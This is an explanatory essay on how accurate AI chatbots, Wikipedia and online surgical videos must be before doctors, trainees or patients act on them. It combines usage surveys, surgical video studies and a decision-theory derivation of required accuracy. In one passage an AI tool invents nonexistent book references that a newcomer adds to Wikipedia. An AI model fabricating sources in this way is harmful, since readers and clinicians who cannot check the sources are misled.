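# Relying on AI in medicine and other high-stakes work: how much accuracy each task requires

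## Medical questions put to AI: the background

Doctors and patients put medical questions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems every day, often to the same systems that answer questions about films, recipes and tax. The same error rate could be acceptable for some of these questions and not for others, because a wrong answer matters far more in some cases. Suppose a chatbot is right 97 times in 100, both when viewers ask what year a film came out and when surgeons about to remove a gallbladder ask which structures to identify before cutting the cystic duct, the short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Most people would call that a good source for film dates. But if a thousand surgeons acted on its answers without checking them, about thirty would operate on wrong instructions, and a surgeon who cuts the main bile duct by mistake leaves the patient facing a second and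 harder operation.

The surgeon's mistake clearly does much more harm, but that does not establish how accurate a source for surgeons must be, or what a surgeon should do with a source that falls short. People had the same worry about Wikipedia before there were chatbots. It applies to any general information source, meaning one intended to answer questions on any subject for any reader, whether an encyclopedia, a search engine or a general-purpose chatbot.

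### How chatbots and clinical AI tools produce an answer

The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that can produce answers in ordinary language. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. When somebody asks a question, the model generates its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on the question and the reply so far.

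This procedure does not guarantee that the reply is true. The first stage favours likely text, which on common matters is mostly true because most of what people write about them is true. There is less writing to learn from on a rare disease, or on a common drug for a child with failing kidneys, and the model can produce a plausible dose that no textbook gives. A sentence with a dose of 5 milligrams reads just as well as one with 50, and an LLM's wrong answer may show none of the hesitation or vagueness that tends to alert listeners when a person does not know. Errors can also arise because the training text contains mistakes and outdated guidelines, or because a patient leaves out a fact that would have changed the answer.

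Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied how often medical advice from AI could harm a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, they write that LLMs have reached the ceiling of the traditional tests of medical knowledge but cannot reliably signal when they are uncertain. High accuracy also creates a problem, because a doctor who has seen a hundred good answers may not check the next one carefully. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

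A clinical AI tool is an AI product for health professionals, and it usually works by retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a collection of reference material, such as medical articles or clinical guidelines, for relevant passages. An LLM then uses those passages to write an answer, generally with citations. A general chatbot may answer from its training alone, but many can now search the web as well, so the two kinds of product differ mostly in what they search and whom their answers are designed for.

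The best-documented example is OpenEvidence, an American service. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC News, the company licenses content from leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Users sign up with the federal identification number issued to licensed providers. The core product is free to them because drug and medical device makers pay to advertise on it.

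Retrieval gives the model a better source than its memory, and the doctor can check that source. But the search may miss the relevant trial, the model may misread the passage, or the passage may be about patients unlike the doctor's own. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on the French-language medical site iamedicale, describes an October 2026 editorial in *JAMA* that made a similar point: a reference does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient concerned. Wu and colleagues found fewer potentially severe errors in clinical AI tools than in general LLMs, but they did not test the quality of the citations.

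Both kinds of system can serve as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice when deciding about a patient. Hospitals had such software long before LLMs. A prescribing system warns that two drugs interact, a calculator estimates stroke risk from a patient's age and blood pressure, and a reminder appears when a vaccination is overdue. These tools mostly follow rules that people wrote, which a hospital committee can read and correct, and each tool does one job. An LLM has no such list of rules to read, and it will attempt nearly any question in any specialty. Wu and colleagues count LLMs among the most rapidly adopted decision support tools in history.

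### Accuracy, stakes, reliance and two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of a specified set of questions that a source answers correctly. The choice of questions matters because a model that answers 97% of exam questions correctly may do worse on doctors' questions from the ward, which are messier and often incomplete.

The stakes of an answer are how much worse the outcome is if someone acts on it and it is wrong than if it is right. They depend on how the answer is used, so they can differ between two people who type the same words. A student revising for a test and a parent treating a feverish child may both ask how much paracetamol a four-year-old can have. Both may get the same reply, with the same chance of being wrong, but an error would lose the student a mark and could seriously harm the child.

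Reliance means acting on a source's advice, while trust is an attitude towards the source. A person can have one without the other. A junior doctor alone at night may follow a chatbot's suggestion despite thinking poorly of chatbots, because there is nobody else to ask, and a patient may think highly of a chatbot but follow none of its recommendations. Questionnaires about how much people trust AI therefore do not measure what people do with its answers, and a harmful error reaches a patient only when somebody acts on it.

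An error of commission in medical advice is recommending something harmful, and an error of omission is failing to recommend something the patient needs. Wu and colleagues illustrate both with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Good advice includes a urine test, an antibiotic that guidelines recommend as a first choice, and an explanation of when to come back. An adviser who adds opioids for the pain, or sends the patient to the emergency room, commits an error of commission. One who leaves out the urine test commits an error of omission, even if everything the adviser does say is correct.

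To compare errors of omission and commission, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate each possible action in a case from 1 to 9 by how far its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. An adviser should recommend any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out counts as an omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less counts as a commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 have an uncertain balance of benefit and harm, so they count as neither. An error is more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale, so omitting a 9 or recommending a 1 is severe, while omitting a 7 or recommending a 3 is mild. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice, because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, and they made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the study.

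### How many doctors and patients ask

Surveys of doctors report high AI use, but they do not all measure the same thing. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which took answers from 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, gives a headline figure of 81% for "any awareness or use" of AI in the physician's practice. This combines 72% who had brought at least one AI application into their work with 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Many of those applications are clerical, such as drafting visit notes or billing codes. The survey's closest measures of medical questions put to AI are the 39% of physicians who used it for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and the 17% who used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%.

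Wu and colleagues state that 66% of American physicians use LLMs. That number matches the American Medical Association's 2024 figure for awareness or use of AI of any kind. If it comes from there, it is out of date and too broad. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 28 August that more than 65% of physicians use AI daily or weekly. That figure comes from a newer survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors. It is similarly broad and includes administrative work.

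Usage records are better evidence than surveys on this point, since they do not depend on what doctors remember or how they understand the word "use". On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in *JAMA*, covering OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. According to a summary in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, asked about 271 million questions. That is an average of about 285 questions per clinician. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most per month. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used the service about two and a half times as much as expected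 from their share of the workforce.

Just over half of the questions (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. As the iamedicale post points out, most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions, so there is least evidence on treatment and management, which doctors ask about most. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged by specialty from 35% to 88%, with emergency medicine the highest. Doctors have most to gain from advice on these questions but are also least able to spot a bad answer. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company, though neither fact gives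 much reason to doubt a count of users.

Members of the public mostly put their medical questions to general chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center between 22 and 28 June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Low cost is a reason for 22%, yet use is more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income ones (28%). It is also more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%).

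The share of adults who use AI for health information at least once a month rose from 17% to 29% in two years, according to a tracking poll of 17 June 2026 by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation. Nearly all of the chatbot users in Pew's survey called the information at least somewhat helpful, but people can find a wrong answer helpful. An earlier poll by KFF (2026), from 25 March, comes closer to measuring reliance. It found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The others may have had trivial complaints or may have trusted the chatbot's answer on serious ones, and the percentage doesn't show which.

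Whether doctors want patients to use AI depends on the task. In an American Medical Association survey, 68% of physicians said they would sometimes or definitely want patients to use it for questions about medications and side effects, while 49% would never or rarely want them to use it for pathology results, which can include a cancer diagnosis. New symptoms fall in between, with 35% never or rarely wanting patients to interpret them with AI before a visit. A quarter of American adults already use AI this way. Only 8% of physicians say most of their patients tell them about using AI, though 30% believe most of their patients use it.

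This raises three questions. How accurate must a source be for a given task before someone should act on it? How should a person use a source whose wrong answers look like its right ones? And who should set the standard: the person asking, the medical profession, the company that sells the tool, or the state?

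## The argument that surgery should not be guided by a general source

Critics of Wikipedia used to express their worry about general sources with a question about brain surgery. On 14 April 2008, Sharman Lichtenstein, an associate professor of information systems in Australia, publicly warned teachers and parents against relying on the encyclopedia. In Deakin University's *Deakin expert warns parents and teachers on Wikipedia* (2008), she describes asking her students whether they would prefer a surgeon who had trained and operated, or "someone who has learned how to do brain surgery from the Wikipedia". She also argued that most contributors are amateurs, that readers cannot judge the credibility of anonymous editors, and that people who get used to Wikipedia will end up applying inferior knowledge at work.

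Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, had already heard the question in 2004, when a newspaper columnist asked it while arguing with him by email. In *Debunking The Wikipedia 'Brain Surgery' Myth*, he replied to Lichtenstein that nobody would accept brain surgery from someone who had learned it from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* either, and nobody holds that against Britannica. People do not write encyclopedias to teach surgery. He added that some of Wikipedia's contributors are experts, and that readers should double-check any source, including professors.

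In 2009, in Techdirt's *Perhaps Brain Surgeons Do Use Wikipedia*, Masnick described a friend, a surgeon at a large hospital, who often used Google to look up details of an operation he was about to perform. The friend thought it silly of other doctors to disapprove, since he still had his training when he read a web page. In 2010 Masnick found the brain surgeon comparison in an attack on amateur journalism, whose author asked whether anyone would trust a "citizen neurosurgeon" with a child's tumour. He answered in Techdirt's *Can We Please Put The 'Amateur Brain Surgeon' Strawman To Rest?* that compiling a reference book is nothing like cutting into a brain, and that Wikipedia does not treat all contributions equally, because the well-supported ones get through.

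Masnick is right about the question as Lichtenstein asked it. But his reply about Britannica shows only that two encyclopedias share a limitation, not whether his friend was wise to use Google.

### What the brain-surgery question mixes together

The question compares two surgeons who differ in several ways. The trained one has had accurate books, learned to judge what is in them, and practised with the instruments for years. Nearly everyone would choose that surgeon, but we can't tell from that choice which of these advantages matters.

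Even if every sentence on Wikipedia were true, a reader with no training could not operate, because no one can learn from text how hard to pull on tissue. So errors in the text cannot be what makes this person unacceptable as a surgeon. If a fully trained neurosurgeon read the relevant Wikipedia article the night before an operation, few patients would cancel, because the surgeon can judge what the article contains and already has the manual skill.

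Other surgeons can judge a text well but have not practised the operation it describes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hernia repair technique popularized online leads to complications* summarises a *New York Times* investigation from October 2023 into component separation, a difficult way of closing large hernias. Experts told the newspaper that a surgeon must practise the technique dozens of times to master it, yet one in four surgeons reported teaching themselves from videos on Facebook or YouTube. Michael Rosen, a surgeon who helped to popularise the technique, said that half of his operations are now attempts to repair component separations that went wrong. Online videos may not be the main cause. Medicare, the American public insurer, pays at least $2,450 for the procedure and $345 for simpler repairs, and a third of the cases in a University of Michigan study did not need it. Still, the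 videos seem to have given qualified surgeons the confidence to try an operation they had not practised enough.

Manual skill aside, there is still the narrower question of whether someone competent to perform an act should rely on a general source to settle a fact that the act depends on.

### The argument in four premises

The case against doing so can be set out like this:

1. Nobody made or checked the general source to the standard that the act needs.
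2. The reader cannot tell which of its statements are wrong.
3. An error would do severe and irreversible harm.
4. The reader can get a better source at an acceptable cost.

Therefore the reader should not act on the general source.

The conclusion doesn't follow in cases where any premise is false. It also applies only to acting on the source, meaning letting it determine what happens to the patient without a further check for mistakes. A surgeon can still read a general source to learn the vocabulary of an unfamiliar condition or the usual order of steps, or use an article's references to find the guideline behind it. An error then has to get past another source or person before it affects a patient.

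If readers followed Masnick's advice to double-check everything, they would use each source only for orientation and never act on it alone. That is sensible where an error would be serious, but nobody has time to do it for every fact. Double-checking also works only if the second source is independent of the first. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia*, a 2024 analysis, mentions that Wikipedia is a source for AI systems such as ChatGPT. A doctor who checks a Wikipedia article against a chatbot may therefore read the same mistake twice. Double-checking does little about omissions either, since a reader who has never heard of an alternative treatment will not look it up.

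### How accurate Wikipedia's medical articles are

Wikipedia's medical disclaimer states that the site does not give medical advice and that there is "absolutely no assurance" that any medical statement is true, precise or up to date. Readers therefore cannot count on any particular level of checking. The medical articles may still be accurate, but researchers who have measured their accuracy disagree about how accurate they are.

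The most favourable result is in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014), which checked Wikipedia's drug articles against the content that standard pharmacology textbooks had in common. The articles covered 83.8% of that content, and 99.7% of the relevant statements were correct. An encyclopedia should do best on this sort of material, so these results may not apply to newer or more specialised facts.

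Wikipedia did much worse in other comparisons. *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a 2023 investigation of Wikipedia articles on 100 randomly chosen chemotherapy drugs. The investigators rated nearly two-thirds of the articles as poor. These articles lacked basic information such as how to give the drug and which patients should not have it. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* covers an earlier test in which researchers could answer 82.5% of a fixed set of drug questions from Medscape Drug Reference, a professional database, and 40% from Wikipedia. They found few factual errors in Wikipedia, but doses, interactions and contraindications were often missing.

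The McGill Office attributes the disagreement to sampling, since each team examined a tiny part of an encyclopedia that changes daily. It seems at least as important that the teams measured different things. An article can be right in every sentence and still leave out the one group of patients whom the drug would harm, so one team can correctly score it high for accuracy while another correctly scores it low for completeness. For a doctor about to prescribe, leaving out that warning is a serious error.

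Measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts articles or statements. Another much-reported study found errors in nine of ten articles, although ASCO Connection, a site for cancer doctors, points out that critics have disputed the method and that nearly all other studies found higher accuracy. The difference in counting would produce some of this gap even if everyone agreed about the facts. If each statement has a 99.7% chance of being right and errors are independent, an article of 200 statements has a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

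The premise about checking is therefore true of Wikipedia for the details of treatment, but it may well make no practical difference for settled anatomy and pharmacology, where the articles match the textbooks. A surgeon can reasonably rely on Wikipedia for a drug's class, but not for doses, which Wikipedia's style manual discourages editors from including. Doses are rarely within the scope of a general encyclopedia, and a corrupted figure could seriously harm someone.

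### What surgeons watch before they operate

Surgeons do consult general sources before operating, and the one they have told researchers most about is YouTube. *YouTube is the Most Frequently Used Educational Video Source for Surgical Preparation* (Rapp and Healy, 2016) reports on 78 medical students, trainees and senior surgeons at the University of Iowa. Of these, 90% prepared for operations with videos, and 86% of the video users watched them on YouTube. Still, more of them chose reading than videos as a preferred method. In Norway, *Use of and confidence in YouTube and ChatGPT in surgical teaching* (Tajsic, Stjern-Vik and colleagues, 2025) found that 93 of 96 doctors in one hospital's surgical departments had used YouTube in the past year to teach or learn procedures.

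Experienced surgeons also watch surgical videos online. In *Use of surgical videos available on social media among retina surgeons*, 136 of the 139 respondents with more than ten years in practice had seen retinal operations on social media. Some surgeons also act on what they watch. Medical Xpress' *Using streaming online media such as YouTube to learn new surgical techniques* (2016) describes a survey in which 64.1% of 202 facial plastic surgeons had learned a new technique from online video at least once, and most had then used what they learned on patients. Only about 8% of the society's members answered, and surgeons who often use video may have been more likely to reply. The surveys in Iowa and Norway are more trustworthy on this point because 91% and 63% responded.

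Researchers have rated these videos, often choosing gallbladder removal because surgeons have an agreed test for doing it safely, called the critical view of safety, which dates from 1995. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct without mistaking the main bile duct for it. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle beside the gallbladder, frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Each requirement earns up to 2 points. It is safe to cut if the total is 5 or 6. If it is 4 or less, the surgeon should dissect further or switch to a safer operation.

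Manatakis, Mylonakis and colleagues (2021), in *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?*, studied the 30 most viewed YouTube videos that explicitly claimed to show the critical view of safety. Three senior surgeons scored the videos together and failed nine. Neither view counts nor likes helped identify the good ones. Earlier studies had searched for gallbladder operations in general, and only 10 to 28% of the videos they found showed the critical view properly.

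The researchers then asked ten trainees to score the same 30 videos after a teaching session on the criteria. On average, the trainees' pass-or-fail verdicts matched the senior surgeons' 69.7% of the time. Passing every video without watching it would have matched 70% of the time. More experienced trainees did no better than beginners. Each trainee also stated whether they would go ahead and cut, and in 45 of the 300 answers this contradicted their own score. In nearly all of these, the trainee had failed the view but would have cut anyway. Ten trainees from one department are a small sample, but the result does not suggest that learners can filter out bad videos for themselves.

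Videos of robotic operations were worse. In *Online videos of robotic-assisted cholecystectomies*, Brian, Gomes and colleagues (2024) had three specialists score 50 widely watched videos, half from YouTube and half from a members-only Facebook group for robotic surgeons. Only four videos passed. The Facebook videos scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. The low scores were not confined to badly inflamed gallbladders, where a clear view is harder to get. Some of the failures may be unfair, since the surgeon had a three-dimensional picture that the raters lacked, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

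Trainees also seem to value poor videos more than their seniors do. In *Educational value of surgical videos on YouTube* (de'Angelis, Gavriilidis and colleagues, 2019), three senior surgeons and three trainees rated the 25 most viewed videos of appendix removal for their usefulness to trainees. The seniors gave an average of 1.92 out of 5 and the trainees gave 3.24. The trainees may have known better what they needed, but the seniors agreed with one another more closely on the videos' quality, giving identical ratings to 17 of the 25, compared with 8 for the trainees.

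On this evidence, the premise that readers cannot spot the errors holds for trainees, and to some extent for qualified surgeons. Practising surgeons posted the nine failed videos, and they believed, or at least claimed, that they had achieved the safe view. The premise fails when readers already know the answer and want a reminder, because they will notice a wrong statement. This is a legitimate use, and probably what Masnick's friend was mostly doing, but readers are best at catching errors in subjects they already know well, where they have the least need of the source.

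### Severe errors and better sources

The argument concerns errors that a surgeon cannot undo, such as cutting the main bile duct. Such injuries are rare. Brian and colleagues cite a comparison in which 0.2% of keyhole gallbladder removals and 0.7% of robotic ones led to a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, though the two groups of patients may have differed. Since far more than 1% of the videos failed the safety test, a surgeon who copies an inadequate dissection will presumably avoid injuring the duct nearly every time. This makes the source more dangerous in one respect, because the surgeon will not learn from experience that the habit is unsafe.

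Errors in much of what surgeons look up have milder consequences. If an article describes an awkward way of positioning the patient, somebody in the operating theatre will notice and the team will move the patient. Surgeons can still use a source for such questions even when it is unreliable and they cannot tell. How unreliable it may be depends on how much harm an error would do, and decision theory can express that harm as a number. Severe errors can also become recoverable if the procedure includes its own check. A surgeon who insists on the critical view before cutting is protected against many mistakes in whatever they read beforehand, provided that the source was not wrong about the critical view itself.

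A surgeon in a well-equipped hospital usually has several better sources, such as colleagues, professional databases and the surgical societies' own teaching material, but these are not always as much better as one would expect. Manatakis and colleagues cite a study in which 27.7% of gallbladder videos on YouTube showed the safe view, compared with 44.4% on the specialist site WebSurg. Brian and colleagues cite another in which curated collections, including one linked to a surgical society, had lower-quality videos than YouTube.

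A more carefully checked source can also be harder to use. In an experiment that the McGill Office describes, 116 Canadian medical students took a short test resembling their licensing examination and listed the topics they had struggled with. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about those topics in a textbook, in the professional reference UpToDate or on Wikipedia, then retested them. The students who used UpToDate or Wikipedia did best. Retaking a test differs from performing surgery, but the time needed to find and understand an answer still affects how useful a source is, and the textbook did worse in that respect. The argument against a general source doesn't apply where the only alternative is no source at all, as for many patients and some clinics.

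### Which premises hold for a chatbot

Surgeons seem to have been slower to take technical advice from chatbots than from videos. In the Norwegian survey, 14% had used ChatGPT to teach or learn procedures and only 2% did so monthly, but the data are from November 2023, which is old for this technology. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons at German, Austrian and Swiss university hospitals in the summer of 2025. Of the 323 whose answers they analysed, 62.8% had used chatbots, most commonly for scientific writing, and 31% used them for teaching or training. Fewer than one surgeon in ten responded, so the true shares may be lower. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of participants had used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions or to prepare for tumour boards, the meetings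 at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

Masnick's defence of Wikipedia does not work for a chatbot. He could fairly object that nobody writes an encyclopedia to tell a surgeon what to do next, but developers do build general-purpose chatbots to answer whatever the user asks, including what dose to give a particular patient. Wikipedia's editors discourage including doses in drug articles, partly because a wrong one could cause harm. A chatbot will often give a dose, which fills the worst gap in those articles but also removes a safeguard.

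The premise about checking is also harder to assess. Researchers can compare an encyclopedia article with a textbook, and readers can correct it. An LLM writes its answer for one person, and nobody checks it before that person reads it. But the answers may still be highly accurate. Tajsic and colleagues note that ChatGPT scored 63% on the American medical licensing examination at first and 90% after an upgrade, and such examinations are now largely too easy for newer models. Whether a model meets the standard for a given surgical task should be judged by measuring its performance on that task, not by whether its makers intended it for general use.

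Chatbot readers probably find it harder to spot errors, because an LLM's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. In Thoma's *Jimmy Wales* (2026), the Wikipedia founder told an interviewer about a newcomer to the German Wikipedia who had added book references invented by an AI tool. Other editors first took the references' faulty numbers for typing errors, then found that the books did not exist. They could check because the references were on a public page. If the tool had given the same references to a surgeon in a private conversation, only the surgeon could have noticed the error.

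A chatbot also adapts its answer to what the reader tells it. It can apply a general rule to a patient who has one kidney, or explain a term that the reader did not know. But if a surgeon misidentifies a structure and asks how to proceed, it may give good advice about the wrong structure. Wales finds that AI makes him a more active reader because he can ask for explanations and follow them up. A surgeon can likewise ask a chatbot for its reasoning and evidence, which an encyclopedia article does not allow. However, the reader has to know enough to ask the question that would expose a mistake, and a chatbot is most useful to people who don't already know what is in its answers.

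A surgical error is equally severe whoever gave the advice, but the argument also assumes that a better source than the general one exists. That was a safe assumption when the general source was an encyclopedia and the alternative was a surgical library. On a broad question that spans several specialties, however, a leading LLM may be more accurate than a colleague, and the argument then gives no reason to prefer the colleague's unaided opinion. It may still give a reason to prefer a clinical AI tool that shows its sources.

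### A surgeon, a trainee and a patient

A surgeon about to remove a gallbladder may forget how much of it to free from the liver. A general source will probably remind her that it is the lower third, and she knows enough to notice if it says she need not free it at all, so she can act on the answer. But if the patient takes a blood thinner she has never prescribed and she asks a chatbot when to stop it, she can't judge the answer. The patient may develop a clot if the drug is stopped too early, or bleed heavily if it is stopped too late, and she could ask a pharmacist or check a guideline within a few minutes. All four premises hold in this case, so she should use the chatbot's answer at most to find the guideline. Such cases are common, because clinicians often ask AI about fields other than their own.

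A trainee preparing for the same operation is a poorer judge of what he watches, but he does not operate alone. He can learn the order of the steps and the names of the instruments from a mediocre video, and a supervisor will stop him before a misunderstanding injures the patient's bile duct. *Surgical Preparation by Urology Trainees in 2021*, published in AUANews, reports that 87% of 108 urology residents used videos and that most residents used them to supplement print. He should not rely on a popular video to learn how much dissection is enough before cutting, since the videos often get this wrong and trainees were poor at judging it. Supervision is a weaker safeguard here, because the trainee may keep a lax standard once he operates unsupervised. It would help him to score a video and compare his score with a senior surgeon's, and a bad video is as useful as a good one for that exercise.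 Manatakis and colleagues recommend surgical videos for this kind of practice.

A patient reading about an operation before consenting to it needs no manual skill, because she only has to decide whether to agree, refuse or ask for something else. General sources serve her badly if she treats them as a complete account. *Quality of YouTube Videos on Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy for Patient Education* (Hewitt, Kovoor and colleagues, 2021) rated the first 50 videos returned by a YouTube search, which averaged 2.0 out of 5 on DISCERN, a scale for the quality of health information. If she uses what she finds to prepare questions for the consent appointment, the surgeon will catch many of the errors there, but fewer of the omissions unless the surgeon goes through the risks and alternatives whether or not she asks.

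Telling patients not to look things up would be futile, as ASCO Connection argues, and doctors do better to point them to a good source. When researchers criticised Wikipedia's articles, a spokesman for the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates the site, said that people should consult a professional however accurate the pages are, according to The Daily Signal's *Medical Study*. That advice protects a patient who has an appointment, but not one who reads that gallstones usually settle down by themselves, decides that her fever is nothing to worry about, and never makes an appointment. She has let a general source decide her care, and an infected gallbladder can kill. If she could have seen a doctor that day, the argument against relying on such a source applies to her as fully as it does to the surgeon.

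## How the cost of an error sets the accuracy a task needs

The argument against guiding surgery by a general source depends on how much harm an error would do and how hard it would be to consult a better source. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can turn these two amounts into a required level of accuracy. The chooser assigns a value to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected value, and the best action is the one with the highest expected value.

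A doctor who decides this way will still be wrong about some patients. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a probability primer for physicians, gives the usual defence, which is that no doctor can be right every time, so the sensible aim is the greatest number of good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions.

### The accuracy at which acting pays

Suppose somebody has an answer from a source and can either act on it or do nothing. If the answer is right, acting leaves them better off by G than doing nothing would. If it is wrong, acting leaves them worse off by L. When the source has probability q of being right, the expected gain from acting is q × G and the expected loss is (1 − q) × L. Acting pays when the gain is larger than the loss:

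q × G > (1 − q) × L, which rearranges to q > L/(L + G).

This fraction is the required accuracy when the only alternative is to do nothing. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the source has to be right more than half the time. If an error does nine times as much harm, the required accuracy is 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, 99%. A source that is right 97 times in 100 is accurate enough when an error does less than about 32 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is easily true of looking up the date of a film.

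G and L both depend on what happens if nobody acts. A routine gallbladder removal can usually wait a day, so a surgeon gains little by acting on an unchecked answer instead of postponing, and the required accuracy is high. If the patient will die without an operation tonight, acting on a right answer gains a great deal, and the surgeon can reasonably act on a less accurate source.

### When a better source is worth its cost

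Usually the alternative is to ask somebody else. Let the better source have accuracy r, and let it cost c more to consult, counting money, time and any harm from the delay. Acting on the cheaper source has an expected value of q × G − (1 − q) × L, which equals q × (G + L) − L. For the better source the same sum is r × (G + L) − L − c. Subtracting one from the other, the better source gains (r − q) × (G + L) and costs c, so the cheaper source is still the better choice as long as

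r − q < c/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the accuracy tolerance, which is how much less accurate the cheaper source can be and still be worth using. G + L is the stakes, the difference in outcome between a right answer and a wrong one. The tolerance is therefore the extra cost of the better source divided by the stakes, so it shrinks as the stakes grow.

The tolerance shrinks quickly as the stakes rise. Suppose the better source costs 10 more to consult and is right 99% of the time. If the stakes are 50, the tolerance is 10/50, or 0.2, and a source that is right 80% of the time is good enough. If the stakes are 100,000, the tolerance is 0.0001, and the cheaper source has to be right at least 98.99% of the time. Measuring so small a difference would require testing both sources on a very large number of questions. In practice, someone facing high stakes should use whichever source they have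 reason to think is better, unless consulting it is very costly.

A source has to pass both tests to be the best choice, so the required accuracy is the higher of L/(L + G) and r − c/(G + L). For the surgeon with the unfamiliar blood thinner, a chatbot's answer may be reliable enough to be better than doing nothing, but asking a pharmacist is so little trouble compared with the stakes that she should do so unless the chatbot is at least about as accurate. In an emergency, though, waiting does harm. If it raised c from 10 to 5,000, the tolerance at stakes of 100,000 would rise to 0.05, and using a somewhat less accurate source immediately could be better than waiting.

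Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply the same trade-off to the choice between cheap and expensive language models. Their "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake, corresponds to the stakes. They compared six models on hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and made far fewer errors. They became better value once a mistake cost more than a few cents (the paper gives both 1 cent and 20 cents). When waiting also cost the user $10 a minute, the break-even price rose to $10 or more. The models are now out of date, but the reasoning still applies because even an expensive model's answer costs far less than most professional errors. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a mistake in a hospital's medical notes costs over $100. If a better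 model costs 10 cents more per note, the tolerance is below 0.001, so a hospital loses money by choosing the cheaper model if that model makes even one extra error per thousand notes.

### Errors caught in time, and decisions made many times

So far L has been the full loss from a wrong answer, but other people catch many errors before they do their full harm. If the chance of catching an error in time is k, and the loss from correcting it is R, the expected loss from a wrong answer is (1 − k) × L + k × R. Suppose a right answer gains 100 and an uncaught error loses 900, which makes the required accuracy 90%. If a colleague catches 80% of errors, and correcting each one loses 25, the expected loss falls to 200 and the required accuracy to 67%. A trainee under supervision can therefore use a less accurate source than a surgeon working alone. Most of the benefit disappears if the error is discovered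 only after the surgeon has cut the duct, because R is then nearly as large as L.

However, users may catch a smaller share of errors as a source gets better, because automation bias can get worse. Suppose a source improves from 90% to 97% accuracy, and its users relax so much that they catch 20% of its errors instead of 80%. The share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught then rises from 2% to 2.4%.

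Repeating a decision multiplies the gains and the losses equally, so it leaves L/(L + G) unchanged. But it can greatly reduce the tolerance when the better source has a one-off cost, such as a subscription or an afternoon's training. A cost of 10 spread over a thousand decisions is 0.01 per decision, and at stakes of 50 the tolerance drops from 0.2 to 0.0002. A hospital that will face the same minor question thousands of times therefore has reason to demand nearly as much accuracy on it as on a grave one. Repetition also makes a rare error likely to occur at least once. A source that is right 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one error in a thousand independent answers, which matters a great deal if the clinic could not recover from a single error.

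### The treatment threshold

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. The patient may or may not have the disease, and the doctor may or may not treat the patient, so there are four possible outcomes. The benefit B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H).

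This is the formula for required accuracy, with B in place of G and H in place of L. When an AI system recommends treatment, it should therefore be right more than H/(B + H) of the time. Its accuracy in those cases can be quite different from its overall accuracy, which also counts the patients it advises not treating.

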